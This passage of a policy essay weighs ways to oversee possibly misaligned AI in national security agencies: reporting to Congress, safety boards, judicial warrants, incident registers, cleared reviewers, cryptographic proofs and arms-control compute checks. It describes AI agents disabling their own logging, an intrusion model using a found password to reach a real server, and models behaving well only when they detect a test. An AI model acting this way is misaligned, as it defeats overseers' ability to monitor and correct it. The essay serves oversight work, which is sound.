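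Patel likes the idea of reports to Congress but notes that existing reporting models assume separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation. An AI system may run all day in the background and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which ones it wants reported, and might need simulations as well as paperwork to understand them. For misalignment, two sensible triggers for a report would be any change to a model's weights and any action outside the system's authorised limits. The committees would still need someone who could interpret the reports.

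### A safety board with cleared staff

Congress created a separate body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), to supply that expertise for nuclear weapons plants. Its enabling statute (DNFSB, 2023) dates from September 1988 and was part of the same defence act that extended reporting on some special access programmes. At the time, the Energy Department both ran its weapons plants and regulated their safety, as it still does.

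The president appoints the board's five civilian members, all experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2286*. The members and their staff have clearances. They review safety standards and the designs of new plants, and they investigate any event that may have endangered the public, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Board Mission and Functions*.

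When the board wants something changed, it sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation at least 30 days before the final one. It then publishes the final recommendation, leaving out any classified material, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject it. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Counsel Stack's *Mission and functions of Board* describes its job as providing "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations". The secretary can therefore overrule the experts, but has to do so openly. A similar requirement would have put pressure on the officials who ignored Sandia's warnings about old bombs for 16 years.

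The board's jurisdiction has large gaps. The law covers certain facilities that the energy secretary controls, but excludes the naval reactor programme and the safety of the nuclear weapons themselves. The board can object to how workers take a warhead apart in a given building, but it could not have done the Drell panel's job of judging whether the warhead was safe to put on a missile. Congress would also have to choose what an AI board could examine, and a board that supervised secret data centres but not the weapons that agencies built in them would miss most of what matters for detecting misalignment.

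Even a board with the right jurisdiction needs access. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the safety board's access to some sites and information, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the following year. A president can also disable a board by removing its members. Patel discusses Deeks's suggestion of an expert board for national security AI, modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an executive branch body that can read classified files. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to take official action.

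Nuclear inspectors can compare a ventilation system with an accepted engineering standard, but an AI board would have no such standard for hidden aims, because researchers have not agreed how to establish that a capable model has none. For its first few years, the board might do better to check simpler things, such as whether an agency keeps complete logs, tests every altered model and investigates each time a model exceeds its limits.

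### Judges who approve hacking

The American safety board gives advice, usually about work already under way, whereas under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 a judge can stop an operation before it starts. An intelligence agency that needs a warrant to hack a device must first persuade a minister to issue it. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision. In an urgent case the agency can begin before the commissioner approves, but the commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days. The commissioners have inspectors who visit the agencies and a panel of experts who advise on changes in technology. The commissioners publish an annual report after the prime minister removes anything too sensitive.

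The commissioners ask a legal question, whether an operation is necessary and proportionate. But a judge could also reasonably ask how an agency knows that its hacking agent will stay on the devices named in the warrant. If the agency had no test results to show, the judge could refuse approval until it did. The advisers could help the judge recognise a weak test, such as only asking the model whether it understood the rules.

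The British system leaves out much offensive work. Its warrants cover hacking that gathers information, so an attack meant only to disrupt an enemy's network needs some other authority. Agencies also do not always need a warrant for hacking that has no connection to Britain.

The judges also depend heavily on what agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the commissioners that it had been storing people's data without the safeguards the law required. Some people inside MI5 had known about the problem for years, while the commissioners approved warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked. The public heard of it only because the home secretary made a brief statement to Parliament and a civil liberties group was already suing. The judges could approve an unsafe model in the same way if its makers wrongly believed it was safe, and then nobody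 would know of a problem to report.

America's nearest equivalent is the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Deeks expects the court to ask what data an AI system learned from and how often it makes mistakes. Patel is not sure it would, but notes that Congress could require the government to include those facts in its applications. Congress has already required officials to review the court's most important opinions for release. She thinks the published opinions show that the government can disclose more about secret programmes than people assume.

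### A register of secret incidents

People who run one secret programme rarely learn from reports about another, because they are not cleared to read them. A classified incident register would collect reports from every agency, and its small staff would look for patterns and publish lessons with the identifying details removed. No such register for AI is publicly known. The incident programme in the House's draft defence act could become one within the Pentagon, but the published draft has no provision for sharing lessons with the public.

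Aviation has had a similar system since 1976. American pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. They report to NASA because it is not the regulator and cannot punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can also usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI register would need to be separate from anyone with power over the people reporting, since an engineer is unlikely to report a misbehaving AI agent to the officer who decides on promotions.

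Suppose an AI agent working for the NSA disables logging on a server because logging slows its task. The full report might name the server, the target and the flaw the agent used. The public lesson could be that an agent turned off its own monitoring to save time, and that operators should keep logs where the agent cannot reach them. A bank that uses AI agents could act on that advice the same day.

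Removing names may not be enough when few agencies do a particular kind of work. If everyone knows that only one unit uses AI against satellites, a lesson about satellites identifies the unit. The register's staff could wait a year before sharing a lesson, or combine several incidents into one, though AI changes a lot in a year. They might also remove so much detail that only advice to "test thoroughly" remains. And a register collects only the incidents that somebody notices and chooses to report, so it would do little about a model that hid what it was doing.

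### Cleared reviewers and substitute overseers

Someone has to experiment on the model to look for hidden behaviour. CNAS recommends that agencies use their buying power to support a range of independent evaluators. It also wants the government to clear AI experts in advance and keep them on standby, so it can bring them in quickly during a crisis. Together, these two separate recommendations would come close to creating a pool of cleared reviewers. A group like METR could send three people to a secure building to examine the weights, training records and mission logs without taking any copies.

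The government would get the standby experts through its existing contracts with AI developers. That makes sense in an emergency, because the developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. But in a routine review, these experts would often be judging their own employer's model, so the reviewers would have to come from elsewhere.

CNAS also recommends having a team of people play the part of a misaligned model. The team gets the same access as the model and looks for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. If the team can use a hacking agent's access to reach a payroll server unnoticed, the agency needs better safeguards regardless of the agent's aims, so the exercise does not depend on discovering them. It also avoids the problem of a model recognising a test, because the people know it is a test and try to cause harm anyway. The result depends on the team's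 skill, though, and a model may find a method the team missed.

Little of this is law. Sections 1533 and 6603 of the 2026 defence act require standards for assessing models, and section 1535 sets up a senior committee on advanced AI. CNAS hopes officials will use all three sections to carry out its ideas, and suggests that section 224, on national security AI institutes, could be used to build realistic test environments. The advance clearances, outside evaluators and exercises are still recommendations, as is CNAS's request that CAISI add alignment to its work.

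Some outsiders already hold government secrets. In Just Security, Deeks suggests that foreign allies, state and local governments and technology companies could stand in as overseers when Congress and the courts cannot do enough. These groups have something the federal government needs, such as intelligence or access to infrastructure, and often have legal or political obligations to keep its secrets. She also includes the public, whose views on unclassified AI can influence what companies build and therefore what agencies can buy.

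Allies look the most likely to find misalignment. Britain's AI Security Institute has found faults in an American model that the developer missed, and an ally that shares an operation has a good reason to ask how the tools behave. But an ally that complains too much can lose access to intelligence, and it would usually complain in private. U.S. states might notice that a federal system was misusing their data, but they are unlikely to learn anything about how a hacking model behaves.

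Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the government, their best customer. The companies may be careless or untruthful about their own systems, and they have been urging the government to adopt more AI. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses suggests she is a little too pessimistic. But the Pentagon responded by moving most of its classified work to Anthropic's competitors, which gives other companies little encouragement to refuse.

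### Cryptographic proof

Every reviewer and overseer so far has to see some secrets. Cryptography might let an agency prove something about a model to people who never see it. CNAS wants the government to fund such methods so companies can show buyers how they trained a model without giving away trade secrets. An agency could use them the same way to convince Congress or an ally.

The basic tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ideally an agency would prove every step of a model's training this way, but that takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. Frontier models are vastly larger and train for many thousands of steps. *OVIG* (2026) also describes current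 proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove how a finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how often the model goes along with a forbidden request.
2. The agency sends a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the weights but stops the agency from changing them later.
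3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions and send them.
4. The agency runs the model and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The auditor learns the score but nothing else about the weights. The agency cannot swap in a better-behaved model or train its model on the questions in advance. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main parts of a proof on short texts took 131 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. Frontier models are much bigger.

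If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its score would be misleading, but the proof of that score would still be valid. The proof also doesn't establish that the agency uses the committed weights on real missions. Somebody with access would have to check that the deployed weights match the committed ones.

Secure hardware can achieve a similar result with less computation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model's owner encrypts the model and sends it into a sealed part of a computer chip, which runs the auditor's tests and releases only a combined score. The chip also signs a statement of which software it ran. Everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the combined score may hide a single worrying answer.

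Neither method reveals how the model was trained. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to record training as it happens. After each update to the weights, their software calculates a short fingerprint of them and adds it to a signed chain of records. It also reruns randomly chosen updates to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded result. On a model with about two billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

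In a simplified version of the scheme, suppose the software reruns 1% of the updates. A trainer who inserted 300 false updates would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection, while one who inserted only 10 would have about a 90% chance. Checking more updates makes detection more likely but takes more computing power. The fingerprints make cheating harder, because a false update has to alter a great many weights to leave the fingerprints unchanged.

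Whoever checks the records needs the model's starting state and final weights, so for a classified model that person would need a security clearance. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or reverse-engineer it. That assumption is plausible for most university laboratories but much riskier for the NSA, which employs some of the world's best reverse engineers.

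An agency would also have to commit to its training data before training starts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that nobody can reliably work out afterwards whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models already running on classified networks therefore cannot get this kind of certificate.

Even a perfect certificate would prove only what went into the training. The agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin would have had flawless records, with every update correct and all data declared. The record does describe the training prompts, so reviewers can imitate them when they look for behaviour that appears only in the training setting.

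### Checks between rival states

Inspectors from a rival country would normally never see a military model's weights. Arms control has handled similar secrecy by relying on what inspectors can measure from outside. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A model emits no comparable signal. Researchers are trying to read a network's aims from its internal workings, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

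Most proposed AI treaties would therefore monitor computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have each country gather its AI chips in data centres that foreign inspectors could visit. It cites the START I nuclear treaty, which involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the chemical weapons treaty, under which governments declared 97 production facilities.

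*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new ones from the factory and find any that a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Hidden data centres get harder to find as they get smaller.

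A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. A site a tenth that size needs only the sort of chillers found on hotels and hospitals, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site will also make it harder to find.

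Retraining an existing model to break into networks takes far less computing power than building the model did. A rival could comply with every limit on huge training runs and still make new hacking models in a building that would not stand out in satellite images. A government can also copy a model's weights without any of the material that inspectors track in nuclear arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, however, that a frontier model's files are so large that someone may notice an unauthorised copy.

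A treaty that capped the hacking skill of AI models would be hard to check even if inspectors had the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that testers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because a better prompt or a little more training may bring out a skill they missed. The closest precedent for international controls on a category of software is a 2013 agreement that added "intrusion software" to a list of exports that member countries regulate. It restricts who may buy such software from abroad but does not provide for inspecting what governments build for themselves.

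The political outlook is also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. For now, states may be able to check whether a rival is secretly building an enormous new model, but not whether its existing hacking models are misaligned, so each state depends on its rivals' internal checks.

### Objections to outside access

The most serious objection to cleared reviewers is that the executive branch decides who has a clearance. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at the company where Krebs worked. A small evaluation group that depended on government work might well soften its next report after seeing that.

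Congress could make such retaliation harder. It could give reviewers fixed terms, require written reasons when one loses access, and have the board publish how many lose access. Members of Congress are less exposed to it, because they get access to secrets through their office and don't need clearances. The law that protects the defence committees' access could also cover experts the committees appoint. Even with these rules, a determined president could lock reviewers out for months while lawyers argued.

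Reviewers can also lose their independence more gradually, since they may come to like the people they inspect or hope to work for them. The government could rotate reviewers between agencies, bar them from taking jobs there for a few years and let Congress set their budget. It could also publish dissenting opinions, so that a consensus would not hide one reviewer's objections. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that close contact doesn't have to prevent criticism, but Anthropic, unlike the government, could not revoke a reviewer's security clearance.

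Intelligence officers worry more about leaks, and they are right that every extra reader adds some risk. If each person in a programme had a 0.1% chance of leaking something each year, independently of the others, a unit of 60 people would have about a 5.8% chance of at least one leak a year. Adding 10 reviewers would raise it to about 6.8%. An agency might accept that increase for a tool it plans to use for years, but refuse it for a single delicate operation.

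The calculation leaves out the worst case, in which a reviewer visits 20 programmes and betrays them all. Foreign spies would take a great interest in anyone with that much access. The government could limit each reviewer to a few programmes and keep all the files on the agency's premises, but reviewers who saw less would also miss patterns across programmes. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit, which is that engineers would have less reason to go to a newspaper if they could raise their concerns with a credible reviewer.

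Finally, few people can do this work, and time spent on secret models takes them away from public research that might help everyone. CNAS proposes a standby scheme that would let experts stay in their ordinary jobs until the government needed them. Reviewers could start with models that can hack, have altered weights and operate on real networks, and skip the military's office assistants. They could also have one company's AI read the logs of another's and flag anything strange, which is partly why CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers. Still, some of the reviewers' best findings would stay classified and never reach the scientists who most needed them.

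### The intrusion model under two designs

The intrusion model used a stray password to spend four minutes on a real supply server, and no published rule would have required anyone to report this outside the executive branch. An incident register would have required the engineer to file a short report on what the model did, what its instructions were and what it could have known about the server. The register's staff would then determine the cause, so the engineer could not close the matter by deciding that someone had set up the range badly.

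The staff might learn that three other units had reported agents using passwords they found by chance. They could warn every military unit with a similar agent, and tell the company that made the model if its staff had clearances. A few months later, the public might read that AI agents in several exercises had used real passwords to leave the practice network, and that operators should remove such passwords and block outside connections. Readers could not identify the base, the unit or the model. But the staff would have only written reports, so they could not tell whether the model had misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

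To try to find out, a standing board could send two staff to the unit to load the same model and replay the second night 50 times. In some runs they would add increasingly clear evidence that the server was real and off limits, much as the British institute did with Mythos 5. If the model stayed out once the evidence was clear, the original login was probably an error, and the board would recommend a better-isolated range. If it still logged in during 30 of the 50 runs, the board would have good evidence of misalignment and could recommend keeping the model off real networks until it was retrained.

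The defence committees would get the full report, while the public would get only the recommendation and the defence secretary's reply. From these, a rival could learn that an American agent had strayed during an exercise, but not how it breaks into systems. A good result would be harder to interpret than a bad one, since the model might have behaved well only because it detected the replay. If Congress had copied the nuclear board's exclusion for weapons, the board's staff could have inspected the practice range but not the model.
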